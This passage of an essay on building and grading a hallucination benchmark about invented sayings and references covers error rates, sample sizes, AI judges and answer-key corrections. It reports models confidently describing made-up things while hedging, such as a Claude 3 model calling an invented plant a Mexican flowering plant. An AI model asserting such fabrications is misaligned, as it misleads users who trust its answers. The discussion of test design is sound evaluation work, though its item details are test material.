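| A, accepts everything | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 | −400 |
| B, rejects everything | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 | −400 |
| C, answers every question | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90 | 0 |
| D, sometimes can't tell | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 86 | 50 |

If the test included only the 50 invented phrases, B would look perfect and A would look hopeless. With real phrases included, they rightly tie, since neither can tell real phrases from invented ones. The number of right answers doesn't distinguish A from B, so a report has to give both error rates. C gets 90% of its answers right but scores no higher than a model that never answers, because at 90% the penalties for wrong answers exactly cancel the points for right ones. D has fewer right answers than C but is more useful to someone who relies on its answers.

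The mix of items can also distort a total score. A program that accepted every reference in CiteAudit would be right 69% of the time, because 69% of them are real. Separate error rates for real and invented items avoid this problem, and a developer can combine them to match the mix of real and invented phrases that users ask about.

A hundred items would be too few for a serious comparison. Five false acceptances out of 50 gives an estimated rate of 10%, but the true rate could easily be from 3% to 22%. Ten out of 200 gives an estimate of 5%, with a narrower range of roughly 2% to 9%.

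If a system gives a source, graders should check that the source exists and contains a use of the phrase. They should also compare each claim in the answer with the source, as in the study of medical guidelines. A source that isn't in the evidence file might still be good, so graders should look it up before marking it wrong.

A test should score an answer's wording separately, because an answer can hedge and still invent something. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests for programming features that don't exist. When the two oldest models invented something, they hedged 4% of the time, compared with 29% for the three models that invented least. The higher rate is an improvement, but in those cases the models still warned that something was wrong and then went ahead anyway. One of the Claude 3 models told Bang and colleagues that "Koponeniella brandegeei", an invented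 name, was a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. Such an answer deserves little credit for the caveat, because the two claims before it are false.

A refusal can also be inaccurate. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which models properly declined to explain an invented term, and found that 11 contained a false claim about something related. A test should deduct points from an answer like "I don't know this saying, but it comes from badger baiting" for the claim about the saying's origin.

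Grading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, and an AI judge can do much of it if the question is simple enough. When Bang and colleagues had a model decide only whether an answer treated an invented name as real, it agreed with people about 95% of the time. The judges in *FFE-Hallu* did far worse at the harder task of deciding whether a saying exists. The evidence file would already show whether it does, so the judge would only have to compare the answer with the file. People should still grade a sample, especially partly hedged answers.

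### Correcting the answer key

Some labels in the answer key will turn out to be wrong, however careful the test makers are. The makers therefore need to date each version of the key and keep every system's answers so they can regrade them.

Suppose somebody finds one of the 50 invented sayings in a newspaper from 1931, in a sentence that plainly uses it. The saying moves from the invented items to the rare ones, leaving 51 real and 49 invented. If Model C had accepted it, that answer is now correct, so C has 4 false acceptances out of 49 (8.2%) and 5 false rejections out of 51 (9.8%). Model B's false rejections go from 50 out of 50 to 51 out of 51.

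A use of the saying from after the test-maker wrote it doesn't make the original label wrong. The test-maker should keep the old scores and either retire the item or move it to the new phrases in the next version.

Sometimes the system being tested will find an earlier use than the one in the answer key. A grader who marks only by the key will then count the better answer as an error. The test's makers should check any source that contradicts a label and, if the source is reliable, correct the label and grade all the systems again.

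Finding an earlier source for a real saying changes less, because the saying was real all along. For "justice delayed is justice denied", Shapiro's find would change the earliest date in the key from 1868 to 1842. A system that had answered "Gladstone coined it in 1868" would lose its point for the origin. One that had answered "The earliest use I found is from 1868", and had named the newspapers it searched, would keep its point for wording because that sentence is still true, and would lose only whatever the test awards for finding the oldest source.
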